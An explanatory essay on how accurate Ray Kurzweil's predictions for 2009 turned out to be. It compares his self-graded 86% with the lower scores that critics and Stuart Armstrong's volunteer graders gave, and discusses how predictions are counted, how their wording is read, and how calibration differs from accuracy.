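# How accurate are Ray Kurzweil's technology predictions?

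## What Kurzweil predicted for 2009, and what it means to check it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has published dated forecasts about technology since the 1980s. His inventions include a reading machine for the blind, a music synthesizer and early commercial speech recognition, and he began forecasting to time such products. In *The Singularity* (2001), Kurzweil explained that most inventors can get their gadgets to work but fail because the market is not ready for them. An inventor whose product takes years to build therefore needs some idea of what the world will be like when it launches.

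The forecasts soon went beyond that purpose. In 1999 Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which has separate chapters on life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. After 2009 ended, he graded the chapter on that year himself and gave it 86%. Volunteers working for Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, graded the same chapter and gave it between 30% and 42%. The way Kurzweil arrived at his predictions and worded them helps explain how such a gap is possible.

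### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases most of his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially and predictably. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each period, so a quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years. Kurzweil thinks most people badly misjudge the future because they expect the next decade to bring roughly as much change as the last one did.

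The mechanism is feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Kurzweil (2001) models this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which means that both W and V grow exponentially. Kurzweil adds that spending on computers also rises exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. He calls the result double exponential growth.

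Kurzweil accepts that every technology hits a limit. He argues that any one way of building computers follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, and that the overall trend continues because engineers switch to a new way when the old one stalls. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits, the latest of five such technologies. The earlier four were mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

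For evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from 1900 to 1998 by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. On a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line, the points lay close to a straight line but curved slightly upward. Computer speed doubled every three years early in the century and every year by the end. He chose the machines himself, but the trend held across five technologies and two world wars.

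To predict a date from a trend, a forecaster also needs a threshold, and the predicted date is when the trend crosses it. Chess is the easy case because programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year and the best human players were not improving nearly as fast. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), which he wrote in the 1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

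Kurzweil treats the hardware for human-level intelligence in the same way. He assumes that a brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In the 1999 book he expected computers to reach that capacity around 2020, and in the 2001 essay he expected $1,000 to buy it around 2023. If capacity doubles every year, even a 100-fold error in his estimate of the brain's capacity would shift these dates by less than seven years.

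The 2001 essay also contains the fitted curve. The calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year come to

10^(6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 2009 this gives about 600 billion, close to the trillion that Kurzweil's book predicted for a $1,000 computer that year. So at least one prediction in the 2009 chapter comes more or less directly from the curve.

Most of the other predictions can't have been derived from the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil himself writes that hardware capacity is necessary but not sufficient, and that software matters just as much. Predictions about products also depend on whether anyone wants them, and a graph of calculations per dollar doesn't show whether office workers will prefer dictating to typing. Kurzweil has also changed the scope of the law. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology, but *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil,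 2010) restricted it to information technologies and gave the number of blades on a razor as a trend that falls outside it. It is hard to see how anyone could derive much about roads, wars or the economy from the narrower version, yet the chapter on 2009 covers all three.

### The chapter on 2009

Kurzweil wrote the chapter as a scenario, in the present tense, as though he were describing the year from inside it. In his 2009:

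- People mainly use portable computers, and most of these have no keyboard.
- People create most of their text by dictating to speech-recognition software, which is more accurate than human transcribers.
- Translating telephones are in common use, so that one person speaks English and a friend in Japan hears Japanese.
- On long-distance routes, intelligent roads guide the car while the driver sits back.
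- At least half of all transactions take place online, and most routine business transactions are between a human and a "virtual personality".
- People wear computers that monitor the functions of their bodies, and deaf people commonly carry devices that turn speech into text.
- Unmanned intelligent aircraft dominate warfare.
- Human musicians routinely jam with cybernetic ones, and a neo-Luddite movement is growing.

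None of these predictions comes with a probability, and Kurzweil doesn't indicate which ones he was confident in and which he included to round out the picture. Instead he uses words of quantity, mainly "most", "common" and "routinely". "Most" is fairly precise if everyone agrees on what to count, such as whether a music player is a portable computer. "Common" is much looser. It could mean that half the population does something, or only that doing it no longer seems unusual.

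Even a prediction in the plain present tense can be ambiguous. A commenter on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, sometimes Y, or Y at least once. Two honest graders can therefore produce very different scores if one takes the weak reading throughout and the other takes the strong reading.

In instructions printed in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), Armstrong told his volunteers that settling unclear terms was perhaps the most important part of their job. They were to ask how a reader in 1999 would have imagined a future in which people "routinely" did something. A prediction had to make sense ahead of time, in a way that someone who believed it could have profited from. This is probably about as good a rule as there is, but it requires people to reconstruct, more than a decade later, what they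 or someone else would have expected in 1999.

### 63, 108, 147 or 172 predictions

Working out what share of the predictions came true requires deciding how many there are. Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of prediction when he graded a sample of the chapter in 2012. He broke the chapter into 172 statements for the volunteers. Kurzweil himself has used totals of 108 and 147. The first appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, which calls the scoring of his prophecies "a difficult and contentious exercise". The second is the total behind the 86%.

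None of these is a mistake, because whoever counts the predictions has to decide how to divide the prose. In his list of 147, Kurzweil splits the chapter's opening sentence into prediction 1 (individuals primarily use portable computers) and prediction 2 (these have become dramatically lighter and thinner). He also splits a later sentence, combining the half about electronic memory with an earlier claim about moving parts to make prediction 6, and using the half about missing keyboards as prediction 7. Yet he leaves two claims together in prediction 3, that personal computers come in many sizes and shapes and that people commonly wear them in clothing and jewellery. If he followed a rule for dividing the text, it is hard to identify.

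The same forecasts can get very different scores depending on whether the scorer counts statements or paragraphs. Suppose that 80% of the statements are true, that the errors fall at random, and that each paragraph holds three statements (Armstrong's totals give an average of 2.7). Someone who counts statements will report 80%, while someone who counts a paragraph as right only if every statement in it is true will report about 51%, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

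The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a complaint based on the same arithmetic. In *Disappointment in the Future* (2008), he went through a list of the predictions a year before they fell due and asked where Kurzweil was getting all the "burdensome details". Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. Grading each statement separately doesn't account for that lower probability, and giving paragraphs partial credit accounts for only part of it.

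Splitting can also work against the forecaster. Another commenter on Armstrong's results imagined four statements of which the last three depend on the first, so that if the first is false, one mistake counts as four. Similarly, the 2009 chapter's predictions about dictated texts, translating telephones and listening devices for the deaf all need speech recognition to work well. A further comment gave the extreme case of a forecaster who makes 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and who would almost certainly be right about nearly all of them or wrong about nearly all of them. The 172 statements depend on each other less than that, but they still provide much less evidence than 172 independent predictions would.

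Two sentences about roads show most clearly how splitting a passage into separate predictions can raise its score. Kurzweil wrote, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel," and then, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." The first is a bold claim about infrastructure that did not exist in 1999, and the second is about as safe as a prediction can be. Armstrong's list counted them separately, and one of the volunteers reported marking the first false and the second true. Those marks give the passage a score of 50%, even though its main idea had failed. As a single prediction, it would have received no credit, or partial credit at best.

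Readers disagreed about whether this split was fair. One defended it by arguing that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, and either can be true without the other. Another replied that the remark about local roads only clarifies the previous claim and adds almost no information, because anyone told that intelligent roads were mainly for long-distance travel would already assume that local roads were ordinary. The second argument seems stronger.

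Still, Armstrong had a reason for telling the volunteers to judge each statement by itself and not to mark anything down for being trivial, so that even "Computers will get faster" would count as a true prediction. He wanted to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been obvious once it is known. The volunteer who graded the roads had the same concern, and wondered whether the claim about local roads would still have looked trivial if intelligent highways had arrived. Perhaps it would have looked like a shrewd sense of where the technology would stop. The rule keeps such guesses out of the grading, but the resulting percentage counts bold and safe claims equally.

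### Accuracy, calibration and self-calibration

That percentage measures accuracy, the share of a forecaster's predictions that came true. Accuracy is easily confused with calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. If a forecaster makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence in each and only 60 come true, the forecaster is overconfident, because about 90 should have come true. Someone who made the same predictions with 60% confidence would be equally accurate but very well calibrated. Calibration is often more useful for deciding how far to trust the next forecast, because it shows whether to take the forecaster's stated confidence at face value.

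Nobody can compute Kurzweil's calibration for the 2009 chapter, because he didn't state how confident he was. A reader could assume a confidence level, but the verdict would then depend on that assumption. If his flat present tense means certainty, a single failure shows that he was overconfident, but if it means "more likely than not", getting 60% right doesn't.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that proper scoring would need a probability for each item and another forecast of the same items for comparison. The comparison matters as much as the probabilities, because getting 80% of the items right is no achievement if most well-informed people in 1999 would have done the same, while getting 40% right is impressive if they would have managed only 10%.

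Without probabilities to check, Armstrong looked at what he called self-calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's score for their own past predictions matches the score others give them. This can be calculated, and Kurzweil is an unusually good subject because he marked his own predictions in detail. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the 1999 predictions as one of its five case studies.

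But self-calibration is a substitute for calibration and measures something different. Calibration compares what a forecaster believed before the event with what then happened, while self-calibration compares two opinions formed after the event. A forecaster who got nine predictions in ten wrong and admitted it would have perfect self-calibration. It seems reasonable to suspect that someone who overrates their past forecasts will be too sure of their next ones, but that is an inference about character, not a measurement.

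A commenter on Armstrong's results listed several possible causes of a gap between the two scores. Kurzweil might believe that technologies are more advanced and more widespread than they are. He might have expressed himself badly, so that the volunteers marked predictions he never meant to make. The volunteers might not have known what was already on sale. The two sides also divided the text into predictions differently, with 147 on one list and 172 on the other, and this might explain the gap. Telling these causes apart requires checking particular sentences and what each side took them to mean.

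## Kurzweil's score for himself and the dispute over wording, 2008 to 2012

The list Yudkowsky criticised in *Disappointment in the Future* came from a member of ImmInst, an online forum about life extension. Yudkowsky's early verdict was that it was "not looking good". In January 2010, Michael Anissimov named seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed on the blog Accelerating Future. Anissimov admired Kurzweil but thought futurists should answer for their forecasts, and complained of never having seen Kurzweil "straight-up admit that he was wrong".

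Kurzweil replied in a letter of 17 January 2010 that he had made 108 predictions, so it was wrong to single out seven. IEEE Spectrum reported that he rated 89 of the 108 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. These two groups total 102, or 94.4%. He rated another 3 as partially correct, 2 as about ten years off, and 1 as wrong, though he said he had meant that one tongue in cheek. He defended the predictions that Anissimov had questioned, but for the rest he gave only totals and promised a full analysis later.

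### How Kurzweil reached 86%

In his full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil quotes each prediction, grades it and discusses the evidence. The paper is dated October 2010, but he must have revised it later, because he cites a Samsung announcement from December 2010 and the level of the Dow Jones index on 16 December. By then he was counting 147 predictions.

| Kurzweil's grade | Letter of January 2010 | Analysis of October 2010 |
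|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 (82%) | 115 (78%) |
| Essentially correct | 13 (12%) | 12 (8%) |
| Partially correct | 3 (3%) | 17 (12%) |
| Wrong, or ten years off | 3 (3%) | 3 (2%) |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

Kurzweil rates 115 of the 147 predictions as entirely correct, or 78%. Adding the 12 he rates as essentially correct gives 127, or 86%, which is his headline score. This is eight points lower than the January figure, mainly because he now rates far more predictions as only partially correct and takes no credit for those. He seems to have marked more strictly once he went through the sentences one by one. For example, he admits that synthetic voices did not yet sound "fully human", and that doctors did not "almost always" use pattern-recognition software to help make diagnoses.

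The "essentially correct" rule is less clear, because Kurzweil defined it in two ways. In 2010 he applied it to predictions that were likely to come true in the next year or two, so his grades for old forecasts depended partly on new ones. By March 2012, in a reply to a critic that 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reprinted in part, he was defining it as having come true in 2010 or 2011. At least one of the 12 does not fit the later definition. He had predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion calculations per second) by 2009, but his evidence was an IBM machine, Sequoia, that was due to begin operation in 2012.

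The supercomputer prediction had already caused an argument with Newsweek. In a reply reproduced on Foresight Institute's *kurzweil responds to newsweek*, Kurzweil objected to a critic named Lyons, who had refused to accept that the prediction was "off by a few years" and called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Both descriptions are defensible. The IBM machine that Kurzweil cites as already running could do a little over 1 petaflop, so the prediction was too high by a factor of nearly 20. But if capacity doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 20 in a little over four years.

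Kurzweil also grades some predictions "essentially correct" when they were wrong about more than timing. One was that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, most of them inside appliances. The market research he cites put the average at about 30 per home, and he gets closer to a hundred by adding the three dozen or so in a car.

Still, the rule adds only eight percentage points to Kurzweil's score. Without it he would have 78%, while the volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil* gave him 42% at most. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about predictions he considers entirely correct, and those disputes are usually about what the words mean.

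### Kurzweil's case against his critics

Kurzweil first accuses his critics of selection bias. If someone makes 108 predictions and seven fail, the other 101 may all have come true, for a score of 94%, but a reader who sees only the seven will get a very different impression. He says one commentator listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out almost everything else.

He also thinks critics read his words from the 1990s as though they were today's product categories. When he wrote the book, portable computers were large and heavy, and people carried them under one arm. "Personal computer" was a reasonable name for a future pocket-sized device that would make phone calls, open web pages and give directions. Such a device is still a personal computer, even if shops sell it as a phone or a music player.

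His last complaint is about dates, because he regards the book's forecasts as specific to a decade, not a year. He adds that when he makes such predictions, his critics say he is out by decades or centuries, or that the thing will never happen, not that he is a few years out. He illustrates this with his bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, it must converse in text so well that judges can't tell it from a person. In a film that Kurzweil was making, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct.

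These are good arguments. A handful of misses can't establish what share of the predictions failed, and an event in 2012 is closer to the chapter on 2009 than to the one on 2019. But the argument about dates fits poorly with Kurzweil's reason for forecasting, which was that inventors fail when they get the timing wrong. For an investor, a prediction that comes true three years late can be as bad as a wrong one. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American who reviewed the predictions for IEEE Spectrum in 2010, pointed out that a business could have got into trouble by launching products that depended on self-driving cars or real-time speech translation.

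Whether the argument about vocabulary succeeds depends on the particular prediction.

### Four disputed predictions

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including watches, rings and earrings, and he marks this correct. He argues that people carry phones in their shirt pockets and clip iPods to their sleeves, that hearing aids contain computers, and that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009. He adds that "commonly" does not mean "always". He is right that a phone is a personal computer, but a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt. The same problem applies to another of his examples, a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also lists clothes that did have electronics built in, such as a running shoe with a microprocessor and a T-shirt with a television screen, but these show only that such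 products existed, not that they were common. When he answers this criticism in his introduction, he quotes the prediction only as far as "jewelry", leaving out the rings and earrings.

Kurzweil also rates as "Correct" his prediction that most portable computers would not have keyboards. He counts music players, cameras, phones, tablets and game players as portable computers. He argues that he never meant only laptops, and cites the text around the prediction, which describes devices that make phone calls, access the Web, monitor the body and provide directions. That description supports counting smartphones, but it hardly fits a camera or an ordinary music player.

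His evidence for another prediction, that people primarily use portable computers, weakens his case for the one about keyboards. He cites sales figures from the third quarter of 2008, when laptops outsold desktops by 38.6 million to 38.5 million, but laptops have keyboards. Both predictions are true if "portable computer" includes phones and cameras throughout, but the one about keyboards is false if the term means "laptop". So Kurzweil can defend both grades only by dropping the laptop figures and keeping to the broad meaning.

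Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack layers of circuitry, would be "commonly used" by 2009. In January 2010 he maintained that "many if not most" of the semiconductors then in production were 3D chips. In the later analysis he still marks the prediction correct, but he claims only that most chips for image sensors and for MEMS, which are microscopic mechanical devices such as motion sensors, are 3D.

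Rennie replied that 3D chips were a niche product. A 2008 market survey had projected that they would make up about 25% of the memory market and only about 6% of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil cites a forecast of 6% of the overall semiconductor market by 2015. His figure covers only chips with layers connected by vertical wires through the silicon, so other kinds of stacking could have been more widely used, but it is strange evidence for a claim that 3D chips were common six years earlier. Rennie agreed that the chips would spread within a few years, so the prediction could perhaps have been rated "essentially correct", but "correct" is very hard to justify.

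The fourth prediction was that translating telephones would be "commonly used for many language pairs". Kurzweil acknowledges that none were on sale as of June 2009. His main evidence is Jibbigo, an iPhone app released in October 2009 that translated speech between Spanish and English. A Japanese version followed in 2010 and became the top iPhone app in Japan within days. He argues that "commonly used" doesn't mean ubiquitous, but concedes that one could dispute how common the technology was.

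Reaching the top of an app chart shows that many people downloaded an app that week, not that they commonly used it, and one language pair at the end of 2009 is not "many". By calling this prediction essentially correct, Kurzweil at least admits that it was late. Yet elsewhere in the same analysis he marks as correct a sentence about listening machines that translate speech and are "commonly used by hearing people". He explains that this refers to a translating telephone and cites Jibbigo again.

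### Strict readings, loose readings and old ideas

Rennie's first general objection was that the predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost unfalsifiable. His best example is from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said computers would be so small by 2010 that they would disappear. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already true in 2005, since people could buy a BlackBerry or a Treo smartphone in 2002. On that reading, Kurzweil predicted only that such devices would improve and become more popular.

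Rennie found another loophole in the 1999 book's discussion of cancer, which lets Kurzweil present an exciting claim to readers while being responsible only for a modest one. In the main text, Kurzweil predicts only that a new class of drugs will help reduce the disease. But the book also contains conversations with a fictional woman from the future, who tells him that he understated the progress and that bioengineered treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He answers that he wasn't willing to make that prediction.

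Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil complains about "myopic" readings of his words while relying on their exact wording himself. Kurzweil's detailed grades support this. When a prediction doesn't say how common something will be, he insists on its literal meaning. He wrote that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", and counts a few military and consumer models as enough. He wrote that patients' lifetime records "are maintained" in databases, and notes that he never said this was common. These defences hold, but they make the predictions rather weak.

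When a prediction does contain a word of quantity, Kurzweil often ignores it. He predicted that computers would "routinely" include cameras and recognise their owners' faces, and he marks this correct while admitting that face recognition was not yet in wide use. He treats "commonly" the same way in his predictions about clothing and chips. A strict reading would make these predictions wrong, and a loose reading would require more than a few models of the eyeglasses. Kurzweil uses whichever reading is easier to satisfy, strict for the eyeglasses and loose for the others.

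Rennie's second objection, lack of originality, is a separate issue because an unoriginal prediction can still be true. Anyone who knew about France's Minitel service had seen a society doing everyday tasks over a network before Kurzweil's 1990 book, which admirers often credit with foreseeing the popular internet. In 1981, France began giving telephone subscribers free Minitel terminals, which they could use to look up numbers, buy train tickets and exchange messages. By 1987 the French were using almost three million of them.

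This reduces the credit Kurzweil deserves, though perhaps by less than Rennie thought. Rennie took the French figure from a 1987 New York Times article that began by saying the vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory" in the United States. Kurzweil correctly predicted success for an idea that had so far disappointed in his own country, and he deserves some credit for that even if he didn't invent it.

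### The predictions he marked wrong, and Knapp's review

Kurzweil marked three predictions wrong. One was that a company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line would be worth more than a trillion dollars. He meant Microsoft, which was worth about a quarter of that. He jokes that PetroChina briefly passed a trillion dollars in 2007 and that Beijing is, in a sense, west of the Mississippi, but he doesn't count the prediction as correct, because he had not intended to include foreign companies. He was right to grade the prediction by what he had meant, but he did the opposite with the pockets.

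Another was the passage about intelligent roads, which he kept as a single prediction and marked "about ten years off". The third was that "most textual language is created by speaking". He conceded that this was false in 2009 and would probably still be false several years later. But he had made almost the same prediction elsewhere in the chapter, that most text would come from dictation software, and he marked that one partially correct while again admitting that most text was not dictated. The second version also included the claim that the software would be more accurate than human transcribers, which might have earned partial credit, but he instead cited how popular dictation apps had recently become.

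The inconsistency became important in March 2012, when Alex Knapp published a review in Forbes under the headline "Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2009 Were Mostly Inaccurate". Knapp discussed 12 predictions and called the one about speech recognition "not even close". In the reply reprinted by 33rd Square, Kurzweil called Knapp's analysis biased and said that dictating messages to a phone was very common. He wrote that "text is text" and argued that a question spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, counts too. Even if so, he had predicted a majority of text, and he had marked the near-identical sentence wrong in his own analysis.

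Kurzweil did better on medicine. He had predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce the toll from cancer and heart disease, and Knapp had marked this wrong after equating bioengineering with gene therapy. Kurzweil was right that the term also covers other treatments, such as those using stem cells. In his earlier analysis, he reports that US cancer deaths fell from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007. But he attributes much of this drop to better imaging, and says the benefits of the new genetically targeted drugs will appear only in statistics after 2007. The toll fell as he predicted, but he hasn't shown that bioengineering was the main reason.

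Knapp also rejected the prediction that human musicians would routinely jam with cybernetic ones. Kurzweil responded by asking whether anyone had heard of Guitar Hero, a video game in which people play along to songs on a plastic guitar. He had already cited the game in his analysis as support for both this prediction and the prediction that non-musicians would be able to create music. It is hard to see how the same players can be evidence for both, since one prediction is about musicians and the other is about people who are not.

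The New Atlantis, which had planned a similar review, named Knapp's entry on "continued economic expansion" its favourite. The version on Kurzweil's list begins "Despite occasional corrections", a qualification missing from the sentence Knapp graded. Kurzweil marks his version correct because real US output grew in every year of the decade except 2009 and was about 20% higher at the end than at the start. The figures support him, but almost any outcome short of a decade of stagnation would have fitted his wording.

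Kurzweil's complaint about selection also applies to Knapp's headline. If all 12 predictions Knapp graded had failed and the rest of the 147 had come true, Kurzweil would still have scored 92%. Marking the four predictions with disputed wording wrong, along with the second entry on translating telephones, lowers his score only from 86% to 83%. To show that the score was far too high, someone would have to find similar problems throughout the chapter, and none of the three critics, Anissimov, Rennie and Knapp, had graded more than a small part of it.

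## Armstrong's gradings of 2012 and 2013

In 2012 Armstrong drew ten of the 63 paragraphs of prediction at random and graded them. This was still a small part of the chapter, but a random sample can represent the whole in a way that a critic's own selection can't.

Armstrong read Kurzweil's wording strictly. He considered a published prediction a form of communication, so if Kurzweil meant something other than what he wrote, the fault was Kurzweil's. Armstrong gave no credit for near misses, but he didn't mark predictions down for being unoriginal, to guard against hindsight bias. He was lenient only about dates, accepting any prediction that had come true by the end of 2011, because he suspected that Kurzweil had squeezed many of them into a ten-year format.

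Armstrong found five of the ten paragraphs true to some extent and four false to some extent. He couldn't decide about the remaining one.

### Two difficult verdicts

The undecided paragraph was about an underclass that had fallen behind in skills. Kurzweil predicted that people would still be concerned about it, that its size would appear stable, and that public assistance and general affluence would have neutralised it politically. Armstrong accepted the first claim and thought the last was almost impossible to check. The claim about size was hard to grade because the underclass seemed to have grown when measured by relative income but shrunk when measured by graduation rates. Armstrong rejected the generous reading of "stable" as an average of the two, because if Kurzweil had named a measure in 1999, the claim would probably have turned out false on that measure.

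Another paragraph was about "virtual experience software", which would let people raft down virtual rivers, hang-glide in a virtual Grand Canyon or have intimate encounters with film stars. Games for consoles such as the Nintendo Wii partly fitted this description, but the kind of virtual reality Kurzweil seemed to be describing had not arrived. Armstrong reasoned that if Kurzweil had meant only that video games would get better, he would have said so. Armstrong marked the paragraph weakly false and called the verdict contentious.

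### What ten verdicts can show

Armstrong used Bayesian statistics to estimate p, the share of all the chapter's paragraphs that are true, from his ten verdicts. He began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. He then weighted each value by how probable his verdicts would be if that value were correct. For example, 0.9 gets a low weight because four misses in ten would be surprising if 90% of the paragraphs were true.

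Each true paragraph contributes a factor of p, and each false one a factor of 1 − p. Armstrong treated the undecided paragraph as equally likely to be true or false, which amounts to adding the two cases together:

p^6 (1 − p)^4 + p^5 (1 − p)^5 = p^5 (1 − p)^4 × [p + (1 − p)] = p^5 (1 − p)^4

The square bracket equals 1, so the undecided paragraph cancels out, leaving five hits and four misses. The resulting curve is the posterior, which shows how plausible each value of p is given the verdicts. Its mean is 6/11, or about 54.5%.

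Kurzweil's own figure of 86% lies at about the 99th percentile of this curve, so on Armstrong's assumptions there is less than one chance in a hundred that the true share is that high. As a rough illustration, if 86% of the marbles in a bag are white, someone who draws nine should expect about one non-white marble, and will get four or more non-white marbles only about once in forty attempts.

Armstrong then tried changing his verdicts in Kurzweil's favour. If he counts the virtual experience paragraph as true, 86% drops to the 96th percentile. If he also counts the underclass paragraph as true, it drops to about the 95th. After a third change, it is still above the 80th.

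This is decent evidence that 86% is too high, but weak evidence about the right figure. The middle 95% of the original curve runs from about 26% to 81%. The calculation also accounts only for random error from sampling the paragraphs. It assumes that Armstrong's verdicts are correct, and it compares a share of paragraphs with Kurzweil's share of smaller statements.

The verdicts were open to dispute. One reader graded the same ten paragraphs before looking at anyone else's marks and gave Kurzweil only 10–20%.

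| Subject of the paragraph | Armstrong | Stricter reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cables disappearing | Weakly true | False |
| Most text dictated | False | False |
| Conversational interfaces everywhere | Weakly true | False |
| Computers central to education | True | Weakly true |
| Students' tablet-like computers | Weakly false | False |
| Pocket reading devices for the blind | True | Probably false |
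| Walking machines for paraplegics | True, but late | True |
| Intelligent roads | False | False |
| A stable underclass | Undecided | False |
| Virtual experience software | Weakly false | False |

The reader attributed most of the gap to different grading rules. Armstrong would call a paragraph weakly true if most of it was right, whereas the reader wanted every part to be basically right. The reader acknowledged that Kurzweil would have scored higher if graded sentence by sentence. A second reader gave four out of ten and thought that was generous. A third, who had taught several hundred university students, thought Armstrong had been too harsh in grading what Kurzweil predicted about students' computers.

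### The volunteers' grading

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, published in January 2013, Armstrong acknowledged that a single assessor is unreliable when the judgements are subjective, so he had asked for volunteers on Less Wrong, a discussion site about rationality, and on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine did.

Grading 172 separate statements largely avoided the problem of how to mark a half-right paragraph. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and worked down the list, so nobody could pick out favourites, and anyone who stopped early had still graded a random sample. One volunteer graded all 172 and another only ten. The volunteers made 531 assessments in total, on a five-point scale from true to false with "cannot decide" in the middle.

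Their instructions again allowed a two-year grace period. This makes the comparison with Kurzweil's 86% fairer, because that figure also includes predictions he expected to come true slightly late. A commenter on the 2012 test had objected to the grace period, arguing that when everyone expects a technology to arrive eventually, a ten-year forecast is impressive only if its timing is good.

The volunteers were also told not to give the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's example was the prediction "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems in hindsight to refer to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but beforehand could have meant many other things. This rule lowers the score compared with Kurzweil's own marking, where Armstrong thought Kurzweil had decided nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. The ban on penalising trivial statements raises the score.

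Armstrong and colleagues later published the full counts. The volunteers marked statements true 146 times, weakly true 82 times, weakly false 73 times and false 172 times, and could not decide 58 times. Of these gradings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight, so that the one who graded everything doesn't count for more, changes the results by about one percentage point.

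These figures are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's 86%. Even if every "weakly false" and "cannot decide" counted as a success, the total would be only 68%, because nearly a third of the assessments were "false".

A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for their work, was harsher still. In 204 assessments, the volunteers rated predictions true or weakly true 30% of the time and false or weakly false 57% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues consider this result less rigorous because the test was neither blinded nor randomised. Volunteers chose which statements to grade and could add a second opinion beside someone else's answer.

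Letting the graders choose their statements can't have distorted the coverage much, though, since the group graded 171 of the 172 at least once. The likelier causes are the graders themselves, who numbered only about five, and their instructions. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, the instructions on Youtopia left out the rule about judging each statement separately from its neighbours. A grader who had just marked the statement about intelligent roads false might well have been reluctant to give credit for the one about local roads.

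### Objections to the volunteers' grading

The volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading. A commenter on the 2012 test had suggested using raters who didn't know, and showing some of them each prediction with its meaning reversed, so that "Technology X will be ubiquitous" became "Technology X will not be ubiquitous". The commenter expected the rates of agreement with the original and reversed predictions to add up to more than 100%, because experiments with horoscopes and psychic readings had found similar effects. Armstrong called this a good idea, but the 2013 test contained no reversed statements. If the commenter was right, Kurzweil's score was too high without this control, and correcting it would widen the gap.

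Prejudice against Kurzweil would have had the opposite effect. Another commenter suspected the assessors of "defensive pessimism", or doubting bold forecasts to avoid disappointment or looking foolish. This is possible, but people who volunteer through a futurology forum seem unlikely to be especially hostile to such forecasts.

Some volunteers may not have known the facts, which is more worrying. The strict reader of the ten paragraphs was about to mark the prediction about walking machines false, and changed the verdict only because Armstrong linked to an article showing that they existed. One commenter thought the assessors' ignorance was the strongest complaint Kurzweil could make, and proposed showing them his evidence to see how many changed their minds, which would have been a valuable test. But ignorance matters mainly for claims that something exists. If technology enthusiasts had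 never come across a product that Kurzweil described as "commonly used", that was some evidence against him.

Random ordering also doesn't change the fact that related predictions tend to be right or wrong together. The 42% figure can still describe the chapter accurately, but it is less informative about Kurzweil's skill, because a few underlying judgements may have determined whether many of the statements were right.

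### Is 42% a good score?

Armstrong thought that even the 30% from Youtopia was much better than chance. When a commenter asked what the chance rate was, he replied that his judgment was a subjective impression. He said the predictions were too varied and ambiguous for him to establish a base rate, but looked specific enough to beat "a dart throwing chimp".

Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that a real chance rate requires a fixed set of possible answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, for example, asked experts whether a state's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guesser had a one in three chance of being right. Nobody can list the alternatives to "translating telephones are commonly used" in the same way. Chance would be a low bar anyway because, as one of Armstrong's readers pointed out, any non-expert knows enough to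 rule out most randomly generated predictions.

A more useful baseline would be what informed people expected at the time. Muehlhauser suggests polling them when the forecast appears, or extending the trend where there are data. Without such a baseline, people have to guess in hindsight which predictions were easy, and Armstrong's readers couldn't agree. One thought it had been obvious that China would become an economic power, because in 1999 it was already the world's seventh-largest economy and the fastest-growing of the seven. Another replied that people had once been just as sure about Japan and challenged the first to bet on China's growth over the next decade, but the first declined to bet on an exact rate.

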